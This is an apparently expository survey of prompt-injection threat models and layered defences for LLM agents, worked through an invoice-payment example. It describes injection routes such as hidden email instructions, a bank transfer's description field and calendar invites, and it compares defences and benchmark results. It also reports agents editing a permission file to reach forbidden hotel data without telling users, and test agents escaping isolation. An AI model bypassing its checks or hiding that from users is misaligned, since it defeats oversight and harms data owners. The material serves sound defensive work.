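# Threat models and layered defences for LLM-integrated assistants

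## What an LLM-integrated assistant is and who might attack it

An LLM-integrated assistant is a large language model (LLM) connected to a person's mail, files, accounts and software tools, with authority to act in them for that person. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, it can send an email, change a calendar or make a payment. Researchers also call such systems agents. One request often involves several services. In an example from *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on assistants, a single request has the assistant check a calendar, summarise a chat thread, file a work ticket and draft a note in a customer database.

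This access makes errors more serious. If a chatbot misreads a document, the user gets a bad summary. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that in a connected application the same failure can change something in the outside world. Designers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do, and which parts of the system they assume to be safe.

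A user might receive an invoice by email and ask the assistant to read it and pay it through a connected payment service. Fraudsters already target this task. On 22 October 2026, the email-security company Sublime Security observed a campaign of fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails combined ordinary fraud aimed at the human reader with hidden instructions for any assistant that processed them. Earlier that month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails that also targeted both people and assistants.

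### The parts of an assistant

The task starts with the user's input, here a typed request for the payment. The assistant's software adds system instructions, a standing text in which the developer states what the assistant is for and what it may not do. It then fetches retrieved content, which here means the email, the attached invoice and perhaps earlier messages from the same supplier. Many assistants also have a memory, a store of facts and preferences from past sessions, which might record that this user pays suppliers from the business account. The software combines all of this into one prompt and passes it to the model.

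The model produces a plan from the prompt, usually in a loop. It proposes a step, software carries it out, the result goes back into the prompt, and the model proposes the next step. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes the loop as a risk in itself, because each pass gives hostile data another chance to redirect the plan.

A tool call is a step that reaches outside the model. The model only writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a payee, an account number and an amount. Ordinary software reads that text and contacts the payment service, which requires a credential, a piece of data proving that the assistant may act for this user. A bad plan costs money only once the service accepts the call.

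The last part is the displayed output, the message telling the user that the payment went through. Díaz and colleagues warn that if an application displays the model's output without cleaning it first, a web address in that output can carry private data to an outsider when the application loads it. Memory is also a risk, because text from a malicious document can be stored there as a supposed fact and affect later, unrelated tasks.

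Díaz and colleagues divide the possible harms into rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. For the invoice, a rogue action would be a payment to the wrong account, and a disclosure would be a leak from the mailbox. Either can happen without an attacker. For example, an assistant asked to "email Mike about the project update" may pick the wrong Mike.

### Instructions and data in one stream

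A model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The developer's rules, the user's request and a retrieved document, such as a supplier's invoice, all arrive in the same form. Developers use role tags to label each passage as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Each role has a different level of privilege, so system instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should treat tool output, including retrieved documents, as information rather than instructions.

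Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally represent text according to these role labels. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. On injected text, however, it identified the role that the text imitated, regardless of the label. For example, it classified a passage in a tool result as user text if the passage sounded like a user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most. These percentages apply to the models tested, which included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 2025, and later models may do better or worse.

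Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that an attacker controls and the model treats as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the text in. When the term "prompt injection" appeared in 2022, most people took it to mean a user trying to get round a chatbot's rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attacker who never interacts with the assistant but leaves text where it will later retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

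Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two. Jailbreaking induces a model to break its safety policies. An attacker who injects a payment request into an invoice may not need the model to break any policy, because making payments is part of the assistant's job. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives limited protection against prompt injection.

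Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor enters on a web page runs as a command in the database behind it. Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, so that the database engine can never run the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model offers nowhere to apply such a fix. It predicts each token from all the tokens before it, and no part of it handles instructions differently from data. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what a successful injection can do.

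Díaz and colleagues make the narrower claim that current architectures do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues directly support it. It is still an open question whether a future architecture could enforce this separation, but designers building assistants today have to work without it.

### The confused deputy and the trust boundary

David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a program that is led into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The phrase comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a mishap at a commercial computing service. The service's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write usage statistics into its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was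 in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

Every check had worked as designed. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own installation, and could not specify which it was using for each file. He proposed using capabilities, objects that each identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without permission to write to the billing file could not pass one for that file.

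An assistant paying an invoice is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The assistant holds the user's authority over the payment account, but a stranger supplies the account number. If an instruction in the invoice changes the payee, the payment service still receives a valid credential and a well-formed request. The remedy for the compiler is harder to apply to an assistant. The compiler had separate code for its statistics and its debugging output, so an engineer could attach the right authority to each. In a model, the request and the invoice are merged into one stream, which is why David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable".

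Many designers respond by moving the trust boundary, the line between the components a design relies on and those it treats as possibly hostile. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security company NCC Group, Brauchler (2024) recommended treating the language model itself as a potential attacker and denying it anything one would deny an attacker. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) also places the model outside the boundary, while keeping the tools and the software that runs the planning loop inside it. Under this design, ordinary software treats the model's proposal to pay an invoice as a request from an untrusted party and forwards it to the payment service only if fixed rules allow it.

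David C approvingly cites a rule from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule gets in the way of the work. An assistant that has read a supplier's invoice cannot pay it, because the supplier has no right to move money out of the customer's account. The task then needs a further step, such as the user approving the account number and the amount.

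### Four stages of a task

The invoice passes through four stages. At the request stage, the assistant takes in text and works out what the user wants. At the integration stage, it reads from and calls connected services and tools, here the mailbox and the payment service. At the credential stage, it proves to the payment service that it may act for the user. At the outcome stage, software or a person checks the proposed payment, the service carries it out, the system records it and, if possible, someone reverses it when it turns out to be wrong.

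These stages are only a way to organise the subject. A real assistant passes through them several times in one task, and the invoice text, which enters at the integration stage, does its damage by changing how the model interprets the request. Published designs divide the subject differently. Natanzi and Tang use eight stages, from the collection of training data to maintenance after release, but only three (retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution) deal mainly with a task in progress. Díaz and colleagues organise theirs by component.

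### Who might attack, and where

Seven classes of attacker matter for the invoice. They differ mainly in what they control at the start.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Where the attacker enters the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The request itself | An employee asks the company's assistant to pay an invoice that the employee forged |
| Content attacker | Only text that the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page | The sender writes instructions into the invoice, or into another message in the mailbox |
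| Hostile integration | A connected tool, plugin, skill or server that is itself malicious | An invoice-reading plugin returns a false account number |
| Credential thief | A stolen token, key or password | The thief contacts the payment service directly, without the assistant |
| Relay operator or traffic observer | An intermediary that forwards traffic between the assistant and its model, or a view of the network | The relay operator reads the invoice on its way to the model; an observer may see only that traffic passes, when and how much |
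| Hostile code on the same machine | A program running on the user's computer | The program copies the stored payment credential or alters the saved invoice |
| Compromised supplier | A model, library or update from a source the user has reason to trust | An update to the genuine payment connector arrives with the attacker's code in it |

The content attacker needs the least access. *AgentRedBench* treats every service the assistant reads from as a channel that outsiders can write into, and some of these channels are easy to overlook. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report a test in which their security firm, Blue41, sent €0.02 to a customer of the digital bank Bunq. The text in the transfer's description field reached the bank's assistant when the customer asked about recent transactions, and could turn the assistant's answer into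 a convincing phishing message. An assistant can therefore receive text from strangers through a payment service as well as act through it.

The classes can overlap, and an attacker can move from one to another. A content attacker who gets the assistant to reveal a token, for example, becomes a credential thief. A hostile integration and a compromised supplier may run identical code, but the supplier was honest until someone tampered with its product, so a check on its reputation would have found nothing. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) distinguishes memory contamination from other injection because the attacker may have planted the text in an earlier session, well before the user makes a harmless request.

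Some researchers assume that an injection always works, so that they don't have to estimate how often it does. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) takes this approach. The assumption covers attackers who work through the model, but not a credential thief or a traffic observer, who may leave nothing in the text that the assistant reads.

### Layered defence

No single control stops all seven, and any control can fail. Layered defence, also called defence in depth, means using several different controls so that if one fails, another still limits the harm. A US Joint Staff brochure of February 2000 explained the idea for military networks by comparing it to a medieval castle, where an attacker who crossed the ditch still had to climb two walls while defenders fought back from the towers. The brochure also warns that repeating one method at every barrier may not work against a variety of attacks,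 so the strengths of one safeguard should make up for the weaknesses of another.

The US National Security Agency gives similar advice in an undated paper, *Defense in Depth*, which pairs each class of attack with two lines of defence. The first line of defence against people who monitor communications is network encryption, and the second is security built into the applications. For tampering by suppliers, the first is trusted development and distribution, and the second is integrity checks on the running software. The paper also recommends that each layer detect attacks as well as block them, so that an intruder who gets past one layer faces a growing risk of being discovered.

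Readers of both documents would have been familiar with traffic observers and compromised suppliers. Neither document has a clear counterpart to the content attacker. Both cover malicious code, but a virus scanner of the time could not have treated a sentence in an invoice as code.

Díaz and colleagues propose two layers of defence for assistants, with continual testing of both. The first is a set of deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software outside the model enforces the same way every time. In their example, a rule blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. The second layer relies on models. Developers train the assistant's own model to ignore injected instructions, and add guard models that inspect text for signs of attack. The $500 rule would stop a fake $88,000 invoice however persuasive its text, but it would also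 stop a genuine one. A guard model can take context into account, but nobody can guarantee that it will catch a given attack.

In the invoice task, a guard model might flag the email. If it does not, the spending rule may hold the payment. If the amount is small enough to need only confirmation, the user may notice an unfamiliar account number. A second guard model would probably add less protection than the spending rule, because both guard models read the same text and an invoice that gets past one has a fair chance of getting past the other.

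A credential thief avoids all of these layers by contacting the payment service directly. The assistant never handles the request, so any remaining protection must come from limits on the credential and checks by the service that accepts it. For instance, a token could expire quickly or work only for small sums and known payees.

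## What published threat models assume about the attacker

A claim that a design is secure means little without a threat model, because a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that researchers who disagree about how well a defence works are often assuming different attackers. It also describes what it calls the standard threat model for prompt injection. The attacker controls at least one source of text that the assistant reads, knows the design of the whole system, including its defences, and can keep adjusting the text to get past them. The attacker cannot change the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the software that enforces the rules. Of everything the assistant reads, only the system instructions and the user's own request count as trustworthy.

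Many papers start from something close to this and then move the line.

### Six definitions of the attacker

*The Stochastic Deputy* and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* both place the model outside the trust boundary, but they address different risks. *The Stochastic Deputy* examines whether an assistant can read data that its user has no right to see, in a service that stores data for many hotels, each a separate customer, or tenant. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examines whether software checks the values in each tool call, such as the account number in a payment, before running it.

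Two other papers propose defences that put separate software between the assistant and the services it uses. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine and allows or denies tool calls. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a way for assistants to log in to services with keys that never leave secure hardware, though Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

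The last two papers are about finding weaknesses. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how servers check who is connecting to them. These servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between assistants and outside services. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents.

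| Paper | What the attacker may do | What the paper assumes safe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Stochastic Deputy* | Put any text before the model, and so choose every tool call and its values; send forged or replayed requests to the tool server; log in with a genuine low-privilege account | The identity provider's signing key, the database credentials, the server's code and the encrypted connection | Mistakes in the record of who may see what; whether the assistant reads the right one of the user's own tenants |
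| *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* | Control content, such as emails, web pages and earlier tool output, but no code | The software that runs the assistant, its tools, and a policy that no model helped to write | Tampering with the policy or its sources; harmful text shown to the user |
| Kodathala | Put text anywhere in the model's context; replay messages, try to take over sessions and try to forge signatures | The gateway's machine and master key, each user's signing key, and encrypted traffic to the gateway | A compromised gateway; tools that bypass it; harmful acts within the user's own rights; the model provider's behaviour |
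| Ganesan | Act as any of four attackers: someone who controls text the agent reads, malicious code running with the user's privileges, an operator of hostile servers, or someone who controls the software image of a cloud sandbox | The secure hardware, the program that uses its keys, and the software that reports which service the agent is contacting | Administrator or kernel access; physical attacks on the hardware; a compromised identity provider; a person who knowingly approves harm |
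| Zhou and colleagues | Send any request to a public server, host malicious web pages, and lure a user into opening a crafted link | The servers, the encrypted channels, and the user's browser and device | Attacks on those components; company networks closed to outsiders |
| Nassi and colleagues | Send an email or invitation, or share a file, knowing only the victim's email address | Nothing special: the victim uses the assistant normally | Attackers with expert skills or inside access, which these attacks do not need |

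Studies that look for weaknesses assume a weak attacker, which makes their results more convincing because an attack matters more if almost anyone could carry it out. Papers that propose defences assume a strong attacker, and their results are more convincing if the defence holds against someone with many advantages. Nassi and colleagues assume an attacker such as a jealous spouse, a marketer or a burglar, who has a laptop, less than a day to prepare and no expertise in attacking machine learning systems. Even this attacker depends on the victim's settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds, and the stricter settings keep out some strangers but not the spouse. Google has since added further defences.

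Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who targets the login process through which a user permits an assistant to act in an online account. The attacker may succeed in linking the user's account to an identity that the attacker controls. In the invoice example from the previous section, this attacker could reach the payment account without sending an invoice. Because the attack does not involve the language model, an assistant that never obeyed an injected instruction would be just as exposed.

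The defence papers disagree about whether to trust the software around the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* trusts the program that runs the assistant's planning loop. Kodathala does not, arguing that a permission check inside a compromised process is itself compromised. Ganesan distrusts the agent and every process it starts, but trusts the program that launches the agent and owns its network connections to report which service is at the other end.

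A design that stops trusting one component usually relies more on something else. Kodathala's gateway can ignore what the assistant's machine reports about who is asking, because each user signs each message with a secret key. The design therefore assumes that nobody steals that key. This is a strong assumption if the user signs messages on the same laptop that runs the assistant, since malicious code there might be able to read the key.

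Threat models also differ in how far they trust connected tools. *ATrust* (2026) assumes that the assistant's provider, the user and all third-party services are benign, and that only the data on those services may be hostile. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats third-party tools and servers as untrustworthy. *Trident* (2026) trusts tools to work as specified and to report certain facts honestly, such as the sender that a mail server recorded, but treats free text in the same result as possibly hostile. All three cover a supplier who hides instructions in an invoice. Only *What Guides the Agent?* covers a malicious invoice-reading plugin, so good test results for *ATrust* or *Trident* don't show how either would handle such a plugin.

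Most of these papers assume the user is not an attacker. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, excludes attacks that the user types in. *The Stochastic Deputy* is an exception, and its attacker may be the user. Many published defences don't cover an employee who asks the company's assistant to pay a forged invoice, even though that request reaches the assistant the same way as an honest one.

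### How one defence can get two verdicts

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) describes an attacker by three separate properties: what the attacker can observe, how far the attacker controls the model, and what an obeyed instruction can do. The last ranges from making a single tool call to running a whole program. Dongol uses a computer proof checker to prove which designs are secure at which settings of these properties.

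The proofs compare the assistant with an imaginary reference version that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys instructions in text from outsiders. The assistant counts as secure if an attacker can learn from it only what the reference version would also reveal. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send her availability is harmless by this standard, because the attacker could have got the same information by asking for a meeting. If an injected instruction makes the assistant add a private reset code to the message, that is a leak, because no genuine request would have revealed the code.

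In another of Dongol's examples, Alice must approve the exact wording of each reply before the assistant can send it. An attacker injects an instruction to send some private data instead, which the check allows only if the data is identical to the approved reply. The approval rule is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, because the same reply arrives either way. But an attacker who can also time the messages learns whether the private data matches the reply, because a match makes the reply arrive one step early.

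Dongol's results cover only leaks, so they do not apply to an invoice that redirects a payment without revealing private data. They also require a plan that is fixed before the assistant reads anything untrusted. Many assistants choose each step only after seeing the result of the last, so there is no reference version to compare them with.

### A resistant model or a compromised one

The biggest choice in these threat models is how much to trust the model. *What Guides the Agent?* calls its agent "honest but vulnerable", meaning it does not set out to harm the user but may mistake hostile text for an instruction. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) trusts the underlying model at the start of a task but assumes that an attacker may take it over while it reads tool results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) does not trust the model at all. It compares the model to a computer user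 who may fall for a phishing email, and argues that an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do.

The best argument for assuming the model is compromised is that the resulting protection does not depend on why the model misbehaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that rules enforced outside the model should block a forbidden action whether it results from an injection, an ordinary error, a misaligned goal or a backdoor planted in the model's parameters. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* makes a similar point about payments. A rule that allows payments only to verified accounts blocks a transfer to an attacker's account whether the instruction came from an invoice or from poisoned training.

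Designers also can't rely much on measurements of resistance. *The Stochastic Deputy* reports tests in which agents received blatant instructions to fetch another hotel's data. Claude Opus 5 obeyed in 0 of 26 trials and three versions of GPT-5.6 in 0 of 30, but the smaller and older GPT-5.4-mini obeyed in 18 of 36 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27 of 36. A company that switched models could get a very different failure rate without changing its own code. The samples are small, so 0 of 26 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%.

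The kind of request mattered too. In other trials, the researchers replaced the blatant instruction with an ordinary-sounding business reason to look at the other hotel. When the tool allowed the request and the prompt had no extra rule, Claude fetched the data in all 18 trials. When the researchers added a standing rule to the prompt as a defence, it fetched the data in none of 18. The GPT-5.6 models declined in all 15 trials even without the rule. Because a fraudster writing to a finance department would choose a plausible request, a model's resistance to obvious attacks may be a poor guide to how it would handle a real one.

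Kodathala found a similar spread. Across eight attack scenarios based on documented incidents, the fully tested models refused between 38% and 100%, and the most expensive of them refused half. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous action in any of five runs. That is a strict test, but an attacker can also try more than once. If one malicious email in a thousand worked, someone who sent 10,000 could expect about ten successes.

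Assuming that the model is compromised creates its own difficulty, because someone has to write the rules that constrain it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what the user wanted. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs in advance because the app's purpose is fairly fixed. An assistant's purpose changes with each request, however, and nobody has a reliable way to turn a request in ordinary language into a complete set of rules.

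Rules also block legitimate work. On a set of simulated banking tasks, Kodathala tested two models behind a gateway that allowed payments only to known payees. With no attack under way, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% because the rule stopped a genuine first payment to a new payee. No attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so in this test the rule reduced usefulness without improving the measured attack success rate. It did block seven harmful calls that the models attempted under attack, a benefit the success rate did not capture.

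Dongol describes a stricter rule. As soon as the assistant reads untrusted text, it loses every tool that an injection could use. This prevents leaks under the proof's assumptions, but an assistant without its sending tool cannot reply to the email it has just read. Dongol points out that a system that refuses every action would also pass the security test, so designers have to measure completed tasks separately. *RATION* (2026) raises the same concern about complex tasks, which may need steps that the rules exclude.

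Even good rules still allow some harm, because they restrict the assistant to what its user may do. *The Stochastic Deputy* guarantees that the assistant returns only data its user may see. If the user manages ten hotels and is working on one, a compromised assistant can still fetch data about the other nine. The design in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* does not restrict what the assistant writes to the user, so it would not stop a phishing message like the one Blue41 produced through Bunq's assistant.

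These gaps are the main argument for also trying to make models resistant to attack. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that some of a user's intentions and preferences are ambiguous in ways that no algorithm can fully resolve. For example, a new supplier's account number will not be on any list of known payees. A model might detect that the invoice describes work nobody ordered, whereas a fixed rule can only block the payment or ask the user.

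Some experimental evidence supports this view. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, tested two controls outside the model and one set of models trained to resist injection. Only the trained models measurably reduced successful attacks. One of the outside controls, adapted from a system called Progent, also cut the rate of useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. The result shows that an outside control that fits the task badly can reduce useful work while doing little to stop attacks. Both controls were simplified versions adapted to agents that run operating-system commands. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to those versions, so it does not show that the original designs fail.

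Designers can combine a more robust model with controls outside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* agrees that a more robust model reduces the burden on other defences, and objects only to relying on model robustness alone. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* suggests using outside controls to narrow what the model has to resist. For example, extracting an amount and an account number from an invoice is a narrower job than deciding what to do about everything in a mailbox, so developers can train and test a model for it more thoroughly.

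For actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, it is probably better to start by assuming the model is compromised. If an overly strict rule blocks a payment, the user can see this and ask for an exception, whereas if the model's resistance fails, the money may be gone before anyone notices. For the assistant's written answers, there is often no precise rule to enforce, so security depends more on the model's own resistance.

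Papers that assume a compromised model differ in what they assume it can do. In Dongol's paper, the model may follow any instruction it has read, but it cannot use secret data or the monitor's responses to decide when to obey. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes the model may also attack the enforcement software. It cites an incident in which OpenAI agents, running in internal tests with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

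### The exclusions that recur

Every threat model has a trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. The same few components recur across threat models.

Published threat models most often assume that the attacker has not compromised the host, meaning the computer and operating system on which the defence runs. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense* trusts the kernel, the core of the operating system, because its own checks run there. Ganesan's threat model includes malicious code running with the user's privileges but excludes an attacker with administrator access, who could defeat the software check that identifies which program is requesting a signature. Kodathala moves the decision to another machine, but that machine must then stay secure.

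Several designs also depend on an identity provider, the service that verifies who a user is and issues the credentials that other services accept. *The Stochastic Deputy* assumes that nobody can forge the provider's signatures, and Ganesan excludes compromise of the provider. An attacker who controlled the provider could issue credentials that every later check would accept as valid. A misconfigured provider can also do damage without an attacker. *The Stochastic Deputy* notes that if an administrator gives a user access to the wrong hotel, the system will enforce that permission as if it were correct.

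Papers differ more in what they assume about the model provider. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) assumes that both the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs the model are trustworthy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the weights as trusted but the model's output as untrusted, so its threat model covers a deceived model but not a tampered one. Rules on the assistant's actions can limit the damage from either, but they don't stop a provider, or a relay between the assistant and its provider, from reading the invoice.

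Published threat models usually cover the network path in a single sentence. *The Stochastic Deputy*, Kodathala, and Zhou and colleagues all rely on encrypted connections, and *Agent-Sentry* excludes attackers who alter content on its way to the agent. Ganesan is a partial exception and models an attacker who runs hostile servers and can record and replay the traffic those servers receive.

There are good reasons to exclude these components. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a benchmark of agents on shared supercomputers, explains that an attack that starts with administrator access shows an ordinary access-control failure, and so reveals little about agents. Other fields already study many of the excluded problems. For example, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* leaves out its agents' web management pages because web security research covers them. Proofs and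 experiments also need fixed assumptions, since no result could hold if every component might fail at once.

The organisation that installs the assistant still depends on everything the paper excluded. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence that tracks where an agent's instructions come from, says that its design leaves most of the agent's software out of its trusted computing base but still needs parts of the host to intercept tool calls and deliver genuine approvals. For the invoice task, someone has to restrict administrator access to the machine, protect the identity provider's accounts, check updates to the payment connector, and decide which companies may handle the assistant's traffic. Combining two designs can add to this list, because each may rely on something the other does not protect.

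Some exclusions in a threat model leave the installer with specific steps that are easy to miss. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools for files, commands and web access left on. The model carried out the sensitive action through those tools, bypassing the gateway. The gateway's rules were sound but applied only to calls that passed through it, so the installer also has to disable the other routes.

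*The Stochastic Deputy* reports the same problem in its own experiment. Its design uses a signed credential, which the agent cannot alter, to record which hotels' data a user may see. The test version kept this record in an ordinary file that the agents could edit. In 12 of 56 trials, an agent that could not request another hotel's data through the tool got it by changing the record or supplying a new one. None of the 12 mentioned this in its answer to the user.

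## Telling the user's request from hostile text

When an assistant pays an invoice, its prompt contains both the user's request and the supplier's text. Defences at the request stage are meant to make the model act on the request and treat the supplier's text only as information. Developers train the model to rank instructions by source, train it against simulated attackers, mark untrusted text, and run a classifier over incoming text. Each of these defences depends on a model judging text correctly, so it can make attacks succeed less often but cannot guarantee that a particular attack fails.

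These defences mainly address the content attacker, whose instructions have no authority. A malicious user's instructions are authentic, so knowing where they came from does not help.

### When the user is the attacker

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety and abilities, reports separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection. A developer can defend against direct injection by stating a rule that outranks the user's instructions, such as never paying an invoice without a purchase order. Astra scored 99.99% in OpenAI's automated tests of conflicts between developer rules and user requests.

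An employee with a forged invoice may not need to override anything, because if the company lets that employee order payments, the request is authentic and breaks no rule. The only protection left at this stage is the model's refusal to help with requests that look harmful, which laboratories test separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model refused 93.75% of 112 harmful computer tasks, up from 81.70% for Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the gain came from refusing more requests to produce fraudulent documents.

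In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the same tasks. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which did better than Opus 5 on the main prompt injection benchmark. A newer model can therefore be better at resisting hostile documents and still help hostile users more often.

Refusal also does little in this case. A model may decline to forge an invoice, but it usually cannot tell that someone else forged the one it is reading. Payment limits and a second approver protect better against that employee.

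Ordinary habits can make the two attackers hard to tell apart. If an honest user copies a supplier's email and pastes it into the chat, any instructions hidden in the email arrive labelled as the user's own.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers train the model to follow the instruction whose role tag has the higher privilege level when two instructions conflict. They build training examples in which, for instance, a web page contains an instruction to do something the user never asked for, and they reward the model for finishing the user's task instead.

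This fails if the model ignores the tags, as the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest it can. The model may then give a passage in an invoice the authority of a user because the passage reads like a user's message.

Ranking also does not settle how much the user has delegated. The invoice legitimately supplies the account number and the amount, so the model cannot ignore it. If the user writes "pay this the way the supplier asks" and the invoice contains a request to pay a new account, the two texts do not conflict, and the model has to guess whether the user would accept the change.

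OpenAI tested how much authority its models give to strangers by placing a simulated message board where an agent could find it while browsing. Nobody had asked the agent to use the board, and the posts on it encouraged improper acts such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, followed the posts 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of samples but never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to get models to follow the posts, so the 52% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The difference between the two models is more informative because both were tested on the same board.

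### Training against simulated attackers

Adversarial training gives the model many hostile examples. An attacking program writes injections, the model attempts a legitimate task that contains them, and training rewards it for finishing the task without obeying the injections. OpenAI calls its automated attacker GPT-Red. The training changes the model's weights, so the defence adds no extra step when the assistant runs.

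In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. However, GPT-Red also produced these tests, so they may resemble the training more closely than an outsider's attacks would. OpenAI addressed this problem in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacking program that it had kept out of training.

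Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions, provides a better check. On its benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is still a large improvement, but an 8.5% failure rate looks much more serious than 0.21%. The number of attempts explains part of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest probably reflects harder attacks, because Gray Swan selected its set from attacks written by people.

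Adversarial training can cover only the kinds of attack that the attacking program finds. After release, the weights stay fixed while people keep looking for new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how a defence responds, whereas a static benchmark replays a fixed list. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

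### Marking untrusted text

When the assistant's software assembles the prompt, it marks each retrieved document with a label or boundary, and the system instructions tell the model to treat everything inside it as data. Marking leaves the document's words unchanged but makes their origin more obvious to the model. It takes little effort to add and works with models that the developer can't retrain.

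Marking text as untrusted does not block instructions in it, because the model still reads the text and has to follow the rule about how to treat it. The security company Reco tested Claude Fable 5 as an agent in a customer database. The system instructions told the model to treat record fields as passive data, never to follow instructions in them, and to flag any that appeared. Reco planted text in a sales record, and the model followed it, looking up another company's deals that were unrelated to the user's task. This single case gives no failure rate, but it shows that a current model can break an explicit, relevant rule.

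In the hotel experiment in *The Stochastic Deputy*, a standing rule in the prompt was enough to stop Claude from fetching another hotel's data. That rule named a specific kind of request, whereas a general rule about data has to cover every instruction an attacker might invent. A developer who relies on such a rule should test it with the model and task they plan to use, and again after changing either.

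### Screening incoming text

A screening classifier estimates whether a piece of text, such as an email or a tool result, contains an attack. The assistant's software can then remove the text, warn the model or stop the task. Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction.

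Classifiers miss some attacks and flag some harmless text. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Users would see about 100 false alarms for every real attack, and many would start ignoring the warnings. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce false alarms but tends to let more attacks through.

Anthropic tested its probes in coding tasks against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. In one test, a newly strengthened Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The probes cut its success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

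With Claude Sonnet 5, which already resisted these attacks better, the probes cut the rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%. This may be because attacks that get past the more resistant model also tend to get past the probes. If so, multiplying the two defences' separate failure rates would overstate their combined protection.

### Injection rates in the 2026 system cards

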